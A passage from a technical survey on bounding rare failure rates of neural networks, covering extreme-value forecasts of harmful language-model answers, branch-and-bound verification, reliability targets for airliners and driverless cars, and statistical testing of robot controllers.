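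Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across questions. They want to know how high the probability of a harmful answer will be for the worst of n questions in use, given a test on far fewer. For each test question they measure this probability, p, and convert it to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

They assume that the tail of the scores has the Gumbel form, one of three shapes that the theory of extremes allows. The logarithm of the share of questions with a score above ψ is then approximately a straight line, aψ + b, for high scores. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one question in n exceeds follows from setting the share to 1/n:

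ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, where a is negative.

Each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −ln p for the worst question by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line puts the worst of 100 questions at p = e⁻²⁰ and the worst of 1,000 at e⁻¹⁴. The factor is then 0.7, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 is e^(−14 × 0.7 × 0.7), or about 0.1%. Going from 100 questions to 100,000 raises the worst question's rate from about two in a billion to about one in a thousand, although the model has not changed.

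Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on four versions of Claude, using requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test questions to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores.

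Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes a single run of the model, instead of the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates instead. From 30% of 7,725 rephrased requests, they predicted the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. They split the rephrasings at random, so both groups contained versions of the same 309 requests. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but it doesn't show whether the method works for new kinds of request.

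The forecasts by Jones and colleagues also assume that questions asked in deployment come from the same distribution as the test questions. An attacker who invents a new way of asking breaks this assumption, even if the line fits the ten highest scores well.

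## Combining sampling with exact verification

A tester who has the network's weights can bound the violation rate with certainty. The exact counter described earlier cuts the input box until no mixed piece remains, which can take many hours, but stopping it early still gives a valid answer. Let S be the total probability of the boxes that a verifier has proved wholly safe, U the total for those it has proved wholly unsafe, and G the probability of the undecided rest. Every violation outside the unsafe boxes must lie in the undecided ones, so

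U ≤ p ≤ U + G.

This bound is sound. It has no confidence level, because it doesn't depend on a random sample.

### A worked example

An example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They might be two sensors' readings of the same quantity. Its two hidden nodes compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, the ReLU replaces the negative one with 0, and the network adds the results, so its output is the distance between the inputs. The property forbids outputs above 0.5. The violations fill two triangles in opposite corners of the unit square, and p is 25%.

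The simplest way to bound the output over a box is interval arithmetic, which computes each node's range from the ranges of its inputs. In the quarter where both inputs are at most 0.5, each hidden node ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, or from 0 to 0.5 after the ReLU, so the output appears to range from 0 to 1. In fact it never exceeds 0.5 there, because the two nodes cannot both be positive. Interval arithmetic misses this and leaves a safe box undecided. Smaller boxes make the ranges tighter:

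| Grid | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided | Bounds on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 4 × 4 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| 8 × 8 | 68.75% | 18.75% | 12.5% | 18.75% to 31.25% |
| 16 × 16 | 71.875% | 21.875% | 6.25% | 21.875% to 28.125% |

From the 4 × 4 grid on, each round halves the gap and doubles the number of undecided boxes, which lie along the edges of the triangles. With d inputs the boundary has d−1 dimensions, so halving the gap takes about 2ᵈ⁻¹ times as many boxes. That factor is 2 for two inputs, 16 for five, 256 for nine and about 2 million for 22.

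### Branch and bound for probabilities

Boetius and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm of the branch-and-bound type, which alternates between cutting boxes and bounding the output on them:

1. Start with the whole input set as one undecided box.
2. Pick the undecided boxes with the highest probability, since settling those narrows the gap most.
3. Use CROWN to compute a lower and an upper limit on the safety margin over each box.
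4. If the lower limit is at least 0, add the box's probability to S. If the upper limit is below 0, add it to U.
5. Cut each box that is still undecided in two along one input, and return to step 2.

The program chooses the input in step 5 by trying each possible cut with interval arithmetic and keeping the most promising one. The bounds are valid after every round, so the tester can stop at any time without the statistical penalty for stopping sampling early.

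Boetius and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks to 0 if the program eventually cuts along every input and the boundary has probability 0. Their fastest cutting rule doesn't meet the first condition, because it may never cut along some input. Cutting the longest side at regular intervals meets that condition and is about as fast.

They ran the algorithm on collision-avoidance networks with property φ2, using a desktop computer without a graphics processor. Another tool computed the exact rates on more powerful hardware.

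| Network | After 10 s | After 1 min | After 1 h | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4_9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5_8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

For networks 4_3 and 5_8, the guaranteed upper bound after 10 seconds is lower than the 99.9%-confidence bound from ε-ProVe, which took about a minute. Plain sampling is still far more precise, since a million random inputs would typically place network 4_3's violation rate between 1.40% and 1.46% at 99% confidence.

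The gap shrinks slowly, as the boundary argument predicts. With five inputs, increasing the computing time 360-fold, from 10 seconds to an hour, should narrow the gap by a factor of 360^(1/4), or about 4.4. The actual factors were 4.4 on network 4_3, 5.4 on network 5_8 and 16 on network 4_9. Much of the early gap on 4_9 probably came from boxes that contained no violations but whose limits were too loose to prove it. A few more cuts are enough to prove such boxes safe.

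Problems are much easier when few inputs vary. In another test, Boetius and colleagues changed only two of the five inputs, by up to 5% of their range, and bounded the probability of each possible advisory. The 125 problems took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes reported for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner.

### Placing the cuts with samples

Cutting boxes in half ignores where the boundary lies. For inputs that follow a normal distribution, Li and colleagues use random samples to find it. Their "probabilistic hulls" are boxes aligned with that distribution, so a hull's probability is a product of one-dimensional normal probabilities.

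Their program takes the undecided hull with the highest probability and samples inputs from it. If some are safe and some are not, it discards most of those whose outputs are far from the safety limit and draws more, to concentrate the sample near the boundary. It then fits a regression tree, a decision tree that predicts a number, to the sample. Each leaf of the tree becomes a new hull, and the program uses CROWN to try to prove that hull wholly safe or wholly unsafe. It returns undecided hulls to the list and repeats the process.

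The samples affect only the shape of the hulls, so poorly chosen samples can make the bounds wide or the program slow, but they cannot make the bounds false. Suppose a hull contains a thin sliver of violations that every sample misses. ε-ProVe would accept such a box as safe. CROWN's lower limit, however, cannot be higher than the smallest margin in the hull, which is negative because of the sliver. The hull therefore stays undecided, and its whole probability remains in the gap.

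On nine collision-avoidance networks, the method left gaps of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points between its lower and upper bounds on p after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, an earlier tool that tracks sets of inputs through a ReLU network, left gaps of 4.6 to 12 points and took longer on every network. For network 1_6, Li and colleagues bound p between 0% and 1.53%, and ProbStar's figures give 0.28% to 6.63%. If both intervals are sound, p must lie between 0.28% and 1.53%. Sound bounds can be combined this way without introducing any probability of error, whereas combining two confidence intervals would add up their error probabilities.

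These rates are not comparable with those in the previous table, which assume uniform inputs. Li and colleagues also say the property forbids "clear of conflict" from getting the lowest score, whereas φ2 forbids it from getting the highest.

They report that basic branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine networks, but not what bounds it had reached. This baseline always cuts the longest side, which is not the rule Boetius and colleagues found fastest. A second test, on networks with a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU, is more informative because it includes both methods' bounds. On the hardest network, the new method left a gap of 7.8 points between its bounds after 22 minutes, while the baseline left a gap of 23 points after 30 minutes.

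### PREMAP and the price of certainty

PREMAP keeps part of a box that other methods would leave undecided. Zhang and colleagues compute a linear lower bound on the network's margin over the box. Wherever this bound is at least 0, the network is guaranteed to give the wanted output. This condition cuts the box along a slanted plane, and PREMAP keeps the piece where the condition holds. In the worked example, this would settle all the undecided boxes of the 4 × 4 grid at once, because the output there is exactly x₁ − x₂ or x₂ − x₁.

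Pieces with slanted faces have no simple volume formula, and calculating their exact volumes takes a lot of computation. PREMAP therefore estimates the volumes from samples and cuts the box where the estimated loss is largest. Zhang and colleagues point out that these estimates only guide the search, so every input in each piece is still certain to produce the wanted output.

In Marzari and colleagues' comparison on Dubins rejoin, the aircraft-formation task described earlier, this certainty came with lower coverage and a longer running time. The controller has eight inputs and two hidden layers of 256 nodes, and the target was 90% coverage. PREMAP reached 78.7% with 0% error in 656 seconds, while RF-ProVe reached 90.08% with 0.3% error in 66 seconds.

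PREMAP's 0% is a mathematical guarantee that no input in the pieces it returns leads to a different action, apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. RF-ProVe's 0.3% is a measurement. The method is designed to guarantee at most 0.5% error at 99.9% confidence, but that guarantee has the weaknesses described earlier. Both coverage figures are estimates from 10,000 random inputs, and their sampling error is probably around a percentage point or less, which is small next to the 11-point difference.

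The value of the extra time depends on how the engineer will use the region. An error of 0.3% hardly matters in a rough map of the controller's behaviour. It could matter much more if the controller will act unsupervised inside the region, because the robot might spend much of its time in that 0.3%. PREMAP's region avoids this risk because a proof about a box holds for every input distribution. An attacker who searches a safe box will therefore find no violation. If the robot's use changes, the tester has to recompute only the probabilities of the boxes.

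*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, PREMAP2, which is at least ten times as fast on control tasks when both versions cut by hidden node. PREMAP2 still exceeded its 10-minute limit on an attempt to cover a Dubins rejoin region from the inside. It also accepts non-uniform input distributions and gives confidence intervals for its volumes. A rate computed from those volumes is therefore a statistical estimate, even though the pieces are certain.

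### Where sound bounds stop being useful

The number of inputs is the main obstacle. Boetius and colleagues tested this by checking whether networks that predict income from census data satisfied a fairness criterion for men and women. The program solved each problem with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes, but did not finish within an hour with eight. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the hulls of Li and colleagues left gaps of 8, 23, 27 and 65 percentage points in four tests. Each run took about half a minute or less and stopped once no undecided hull had a probability above 0.1%. Longer runs would narrow these gaps, but halving one could take hundreds of times as many hulls.

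The program in *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on hidden nodes instead of cutting inputs. It picks a node and solves separately for the cases where the node's sum is negative and where it is not, so it no longer has to approximate the ReLU there. Wang and Tsiotras tested whether networks meet a requirement on at least 95% of noisy inputs, and counted the problems solved within two minutes. The table compares the better of their two versions with the input-cutting program of Boetius and colleagues.

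| Problem set | Inputs | Solved by cutting inputs | Solved by cutting at nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Text classifiers | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Cutting at nodes produces slanted pieces again, and Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probabilities of these pieces by sampling. Nearly all their answers hold with more than 99.99% confidence, not with certainty. But with plain sampling, 180 tests without a violation are enough to show with 99.99% confidence that the violation rate is at most 5%, since 0.95¹⁸⁰ is just below 0.0001. The method would clearly improve on sampling only if the probabilities of the pieces were exact.

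Larger networks are also harder to analyse, because approximation errors build up from layer to layer. On digit classifiers with 1,024 nodes per layer, the better version solved every problem with two hidden layers, 93% with six and 57% with ten. On the census networks, however, increasing the size to as many as 10,000 nodes hardly affected the run time. Boetius and colleagues caution that these larger networks predicted no better than the small ones and may have had equally simple decision boundaries.

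A sound bound also requires a formula for the probability of each box. Such formulas exist for independent inputs with known distributions and for many mixtures and networks of dependent variables. A correlated normal distribution also works if the tester adds a linear layer that turns independent inputs into correlated ones. For a robot, the distribution of states is usually available only as a log or a simulator. The tester can fit a formula to the log, but the bound is then certain only for the fitted distribution. Sampling requires only a way to draw inputs.

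Finally, the undecided part may be much larger than the rate of interest. After an hour, the bounds for network 4_9 still differed by 0.21 percentage points, which is 2,100 times one in a million. Sampling can help here. Once the boxes are fixed, the tester draws new inputs from the undecided boxes only, choosing each box in proportion to its probability. If r is an upper limit on the violation rate among those inputs, then, with the same confidence,

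p ≤ U + G·r.

Suppose the verifier has proved 99% of the input set safe and left 1% undecided. By the rule of three, 3,000 random tests without a violation in the undecided part show with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001%. Plain sampling would need 300,000 such tests for the same bound. The combination saves time only if the proofs take less time than the tests they replace. For network 4_9 they take longer, because plain sampling could test about 7 billion inputs in the hour that branch and bound needed.

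### Choosing a method

If the weights are available, an ordinary verifier is worth running first, since a yes/no check takes much less computation than counting violations, and a proof that the property holds would show that the violation rate is zero.

If the check fails or times out, the next step is to work out how long plain sampling would take. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a target p₀ takes at least 3/p₀ tests. At the speed reported for the collision-avoidance networks, a target of one in a billion takes about 25 minutes. At 3 milliseconds per test, as on the large image classifiers, a target of one in a million takes two and a half hours.

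| Weights needed | Inputs | Target rate | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any number | High enough to afford 3/p₀ tests or more | Plain sampling | Upper bound with a chosen confidence |
| No | Any number, if a score or predictor leads to the failures | Too low for plain sampling | Multilevel splitting or a learned proposal | Estimate that may miss whole failure regions |
| Yes | About ten in the published example | Too low for plain sampling | Importance sampling with every dominating point | Upper bound with a chosen confidence, for normal inputs |
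| Yes | Up to about seven | Tenths of a percent or more | Branch and bound, with or without samples to place the cuts | Certain bounds, for a known distribution |

The limits on the number of inputs are rough because they come from a few small networks. Branch and bound is worth the computation mainly when even a small chance of error is unacceptable or when the tester needs regions that stay safe if the input distribution changes. Marzari and colleagues likewise recommend region-finding tools for locating and measuring unsafe regions, and probabilistic methods or linear approximations for networks with many inputs.

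None of these methods gives a guarantee for a network with many inputs, a known counterexample and a target failure rate too low for plain sampling, unless the tester can justify further assumptions about where the network fails. An engineer can still let such a network act alone inside the boxes that a verifier has proved safe and use a shield everywhere else. The undecided part of the input space then limits how often the network can act without the shield.

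## How much evidence a robot or vehicle needs

The right method depends on the target failure rate, which engineers usually state per hour, per mile or per mission rather than per input. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. A violation rate of p = 10⁻⁵ therefore means one violation every 2.8 hours on average, if the robot encounters violating inputs as often in use as in the test.

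To find how many tests a target requires, the tester divides the tolerable hourly failure rate by 36,000 to get p. By the rule of three, the tester then needs about 3/p tests with no failures for 95% confidence.

| Tolerable violations | p per decision | Clean independent samples | Clean hours of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2.8 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 8.3 |
| One in 1,000 hours | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 108 million | 3,000 |
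| One in 100,000 hours | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10.8 billion | 300,000 (34 years) |
| One in a billion hours | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 108 trillion | 3 billion (342,000 years) |

The last column is always three times the tolerable interval between violations. A faster controller needs a smaller p but also makes more decisions per hour, and the two effects cancel.

Successive decisions aren't independent, so it is safer to count complete rollouts. If a trip lasts two minutes, one failure in 1,000 hours is one in 30,000 trips. The tester then needs 90,000 trips without a failure, which again take 3,000 hours. A target for collisions may allow more violations, since many do no harm, but the tester then needs evidence of how often a violation leads to a collision.

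### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

The strictest targets come from transport. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour for civil airliners, which excluded software faults, and 10⁻¹² failures per hour for a processor on urban trains. Even a system that just meets the airliner limit still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

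Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what such a target means for testing. If P is the tolerable probability of failure in a mission of length t, and the software handles K inputs per unit of time, the required failure rate per input is

p = −ln(1−P) / (Kt).

If the probability P of failure during a ten-hour mission is 10⁻⁹ and the system receives ten inputs per second, the probability p of failure per input is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. One copy of the system would then run for ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies tested in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli thought that test budgets would rarely cover more than ten copies.

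Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, the reliability growth model. The developer fixes each fault as it appears, plots the falling failure rate, and extends the curve to predict the rate after further fixes. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. By extending that curve, they found that the developer would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and that the last fault alone would take 340,000 years to appear. The model also assumes that fixes work, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by an unknown amount. Retraining a neural network changes far more than a typical software fix does.

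Redundancy doesn't remove the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two controllers that each fail on one input in 100,000 would fail together on one in ten billion only if their failures were independent, and measuring how often they do fail together takes as much testing as before.

Faster computing has changed part of this argument. The target of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ requires about 10¹⁵ tests without a failure. The small navigation networks described earlier process a million inputs in at most 0.6 seconds, so this would take about 20 years on one such machine and a week on a thousand. Butler and Finelli had noted that testing can reach this range if the system acts rarely and each test takes far less time than the interval between its actions. But nobody has 10¹⁵ independent sensor readings from a robot in use,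 so the test inputs would have to come from a simulator or a box of inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about software in general in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They wrote that inexpensive simulation had made very long tests feasible, and that the main doubts had shifted to whether the test equipment was sound and whether the program that judged each answer was right. They also rejected the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, arguing that the achievable limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

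*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, but includes a caution that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Bayesian replies and what they assume

One reply is that testers know more than the test results. They know who built the system, how earlier versions performed and what a verifier has proved. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test. Littlewood and Strigini describe the tester's initial belief about the failure rate with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

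((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

For a tester with no prior knowledge, they set a = 1 and b = 0, so the probability of running another t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and it reaches 95% only for periods of about 53 hours or less.

Prior knowledge improves these odds, but it has to supply nearly all of the confidence. With a = 1, the median time to the next failure is b + t₀. A tester who wants a median of a million hours but can test for only a thousand needs b = 999,000, which means believing in a median of 999,000 hours before the test begins.

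A good record with earlier products cannot easily justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the tester had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes, this probability is about 92%. The calculation also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between programs.

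A more promising argument starts from the probability that the system has no faults at all. In their later paper, Littlewood and Strigini observe that careful design and proofs are evidence that a system has no faults, not that it has a particular failure rate above zero. Suppose a tester is 90% sure that a controller can never fail and assumes the worst possible failure rate if it can. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of another 1,000 is at least 97%, compared with 50% for the tester with no prior knowledge. The probability of a failure stays below 10% over any period, however long.

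For neural networks, this argument depends on the verifier's result. A proof that the property holds would support the 90%, although it covers only a mathematical model of the robot's surroundings. A counterexample that the robot can actually reach reduces the 90% to zero, and the tester must go back to counting hours without a failure.

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that where they can, a developer who merely follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

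### What road mileage can resolve

Driverless cars have an easier target than airliners because the usual benchmark is a human driver. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about a RAND study, gives the American rates per 100 million miles driven as 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is below the human one, driverless cars would have to drive 1.6 million miles without a crash, 3.9 million without an injury or 275 million without a death.

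Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to drive the distance needed to assess their death rate, while 10,000 cars would take six weeks. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a 50% chance of showing that it was safer would require about 5 billion miles, which would take 100 cars 225 years.

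In the RAND study *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a car's safety would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles of driving, depending on the type of event measured and the precision required. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide this evidence before the car went on sale.

Ten years later, Waymo has driven the smallest of those distances, with paying passengers on board for much of it. It has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles in five US metropolitan areas up to June 2026 and compared its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance. It publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, from which the approximate crash counts can be calculated. The intervals in the table are calculated as if the human benchmark were exact.

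| Event | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79% to 84% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78% to 86% |
| Crash with a serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance cannot explain differences of this size, even for serious injuries. But the distance is too short to show that a fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers, who would cause about three over the same distance at the national rate. Even if a fleet had no deaths, its upper limit would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is no better than the human rate. A single death would raise the limit to 1.75.

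The time needed to show that the cars cause fewer deaths depends on how much safer they are. If they reduce deaths by 82%, as they do injuries, a test planned for 435 million miles, with at most one death allowed, would have a 79% chance of success. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in an earlier update, the remaining distance would take about 41 weeks. If the reduction were only 20%, the 5 billion miles would take 24 years at the same pace.

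Even this record is far too short to demonstrate the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 270 million miles is about 11 million hours, so an event that never occurred could still have a rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 280 times the target.

The comparison also has limits that more miles won't remove. Waymo uses human benchmarks for surface streets, so the results don't carry over to freeways. The totals combine several years, cities and any changes to the software, so an average can hide a place where the cars do worse. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, but a higher rate in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

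All this evidence came after the cars were on the road. Kalra expected this, and warned that overly strict safety standards might prevent the deployment that would produce the evidence.

### Robots with no recorded violations

Most robot studies have far less data. In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) used sampling to build a safety layer for a small wheeled robot and a water-monitoring boat. They recorded the situations in which a trained controller had collided, then ran ε-ProVe, the region-finding method described earlier, around each one to map the unsafe inputs. These regions help set how far the robot must stay from an obstacle.

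A control barrier function then enforces that distance. It assigns each state a number h, here the squared distance to the obstacle minus the squared safe distance, so h is negative when the robot is too close. The safety layer requires

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0, with α a positive constant.

The robot may approach an obstacle quickly while h is large, but it must slow its approach as h shrinks, and at h = 0 it may not come any closer. If the network's chosen speed and turning rate would break this condition, an optimiser finds the smallest correction that satisfies it.

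Marzari and colleagues report no collisions in 100 simulated trajectories. The zero-failure bound then gives 95% confidence that the collision rate is at most 3.0% per trajectory. For the real wheeled robot, they took the three best controllers from one training method and report average results from ten trajectories. The share of runs that ended in a collision was 24.9% without the safety layer and zero with it.

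It isn't clear whether the ten trajectories are a total or ten per controller, and the strength of the evidence depends on which. Ten clean runs give an upper limit of 25.9% on the collision rate, which is higher than the rate without the safety layer. If the layer had done nothing, the robot would still have had a 5.7% chance of ten clean runs. Thirty clean runs would lower the limit to 9.5%, and the chance of getting them with an ineffective layer would be about 0.02%. So the experiment may well show that the layer helps, but it falls far short of guaranteeing safety. Showing a collision rate below one in 1,000 would take 2,995 clean runs.

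### Guarantees for simulated rollouts

Simulation makes it practical to run this many tests. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds the statistical test into training. The program trains a controller for a region of starting states and then tests it on new random scenarios. If the controller breaks a safety rule or falls short of the promised performance in any scenario, the program adds that scenario to the training set and tries again. After a pass, it enlarges the region and repeats. A pass requires 459 scenarios without a failure, which by Wilks's formula gives 99% confidence that the controller fails in at most 1% of scenarios.

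The final region was 6.14 times as large as a mathematically certified region for a cart that balances a pole, and 224 times as large for a drone with four rotors. The cart has four state variables and the drone has twelve, so if the figures are ratios of volume, both correspond to an average stretch of about 57% along each axis.

The drone's original region fills only 0.45% of the enlarged one. A controller could therefore meet a 1% limit on the enlarged region and still fail everywhere in the original, where the drone may spend most of its time. Curcio and colleagues tested the original region separately, and their controllers passed there too. Four versions of a standard learning algorithm failed the test on both regions and both machines, with violation rates of 2.6% to 54%.

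Repeated attempts weaken the stated confidence, just as testing many boxes does in ε-ProVe. Dividing δ among 20 planned attempts would restore the guarantee, but each test would then need 757 scenarios instead of 459.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollout guarantee that also tolerates some failures. A safety certificate is a function, often a neural network, that marks the states from which a controller should be able to stay safe. The tester draws starting states from the marked set, simulates a rollout of fixed duration from each and counts the failures. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit then gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with rollouts in place of single inputs. If too many rollouts fail, the tester shrinks the marked set to states that the certificate rates as safer.

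Wang and colleagues used a million rollouts of a simulated racing car, with a failure limit of 1% and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. The confidence is very high, but the limit is loose enough to allow about 9,370 failures. With no failures, the same sample would give a limit of 0.0023% at the same confidence.

Each rollout also lasted only two seconds. An hour of driving contains 1,800 two-second periods, and if each had an independent 1% chance of failure, the car would almost never get through the hour. It did much better in the actual races. Most of the learned certificates kept it free of collisions in all 100 races, but with the certificate from one training run, only 94 races were collision-free. A 1% limit on two-second rollouts doesn't rule out that result, because a race lasts longer and visits states in different proportions than the rollouts do.

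### From the simulator to the real machine

A bound from simulated rollouts applies to the simulator. For a physical robot, the assumption that the trajectories sampled in training are representative of those in deployment is usually the hardest to justify. Prashant and Easwaran (2026) make this assumption in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* and call it trivial. Wang and colleagues list sensor noise, delays, disturbances and errors in the model of the robot's motion among the sources of real-world uncertainty.

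A controller that passes the statistical test in one simulator can fail in another. Curcio and colleagues took drone controllers from the first stage of training, after they had passed the test on the small region. Two of them failed to complete a course in a more detailed simulator, though the course may have taken them outside that region. The final controllers completed it and also flew a real drone. Each cart controller ran the real cart under six conditions, from three chosen starting positions with and without a strong fan. Even if the conditions had been drawn at random, six runs without a failure would leave an upper limit of 39% on the failure rate. Curcio and colleagues leave a tighter link between the test and real-world guarantees to future work.

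A tester can include the gap in the bound by measuring it. Run the real robot, simulate the same trip from the same start, and record the largest distance between the two paths. Let η be the probability that this distance exceeds some margin d, and let p_sim(d) be the probability that a simulated run comes within d of an obstacle. If a real run ends in a collision, either it strayed more than d from its simulated twin or the twin came within d of the obstacle. Therefore

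p_real ≤ p_sim(d) + η.

Both terms need an upper limit, and the probabilities that each limit is wrong add up. Suppose a million simulated runs all keep the required distance, and 300 real runs all stay within d of their simulated twins. At 97.5% confidence each, the upper limits are 0.0004% for the first term and 1.2% for the second, so the total is 1.2% at 95% confidence. A billion simulated runs would not noticeably lower this total.

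The 300 real runs would give a better result on their own. If none ended in a collision, they would show that p_real is at most 1.0%. For an upper limit like this, simulation helps only if the tester can reuse measurements of the gap from elsewhere, such as thousands of trips by the same robot under earlier controllers. This reuse is valid only if the gap is no larger under the new controller, which may drive faster or turn more sharply.

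Pairing is more useful when failures are common and the aim is to estimate their rate. If 10% of real runs fail and the simulator predicts the wrong outcome in only 1% of pairs, the tester can correct the simulated failure rate by the average difference between real and simulated outcomes within pairs. This needs about a ninth as many real runs as direct counting for the same precision, if simulated runs are plentiful.

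### A specimen report

The following report describes an imaginary test of a warehouse robot. A reader would need each of these facts to judge the result.

| Fact | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Controller version 3.2 with its shield on; weights frozen before the first test run |
| Counted event | Contact with any object; in simulation, also passing within 5 cm of one |
| Unit | One two-minute trip, or 1,200 decisions |
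| Sampling distribution | A generator fitted to one warehouse's March logs draws the start, target and shelf layout afresh for each trip |
| Plan | 30,000 simulated and 600 real trips, fixed in advance |
| Simulated trips | 4 events; upper limit 0.034% at 97.5% confidence |
| Simulator gap | 20,000 earlier trips under older controllers, none more than 5 cm from its simulated twin; upper limit 0.018% at 97.5% confidence |
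| Combined limit | 0.053% of trips at 95% confidence, or one collision per 63 hours |
| Real trips | No collisions; on their own, an upper limit of 0.50% at 95% confidence, or one collision per 6.7 hours |
| Earlier attempts | None; no other version took this test |
| Known violations | A verifier found inputs on which the network alone steers towards a shelf; the shield blocked all of them |
| Not covered | Pedestrians, wet floors, other warehouses, retrained versions |

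The limit of one collision per 63 hours depends on the gap being no larger for version 3.2 than for the older controllers. Without that assumption, the limit has to come from the 600 real trips, and it is about nine times as high.
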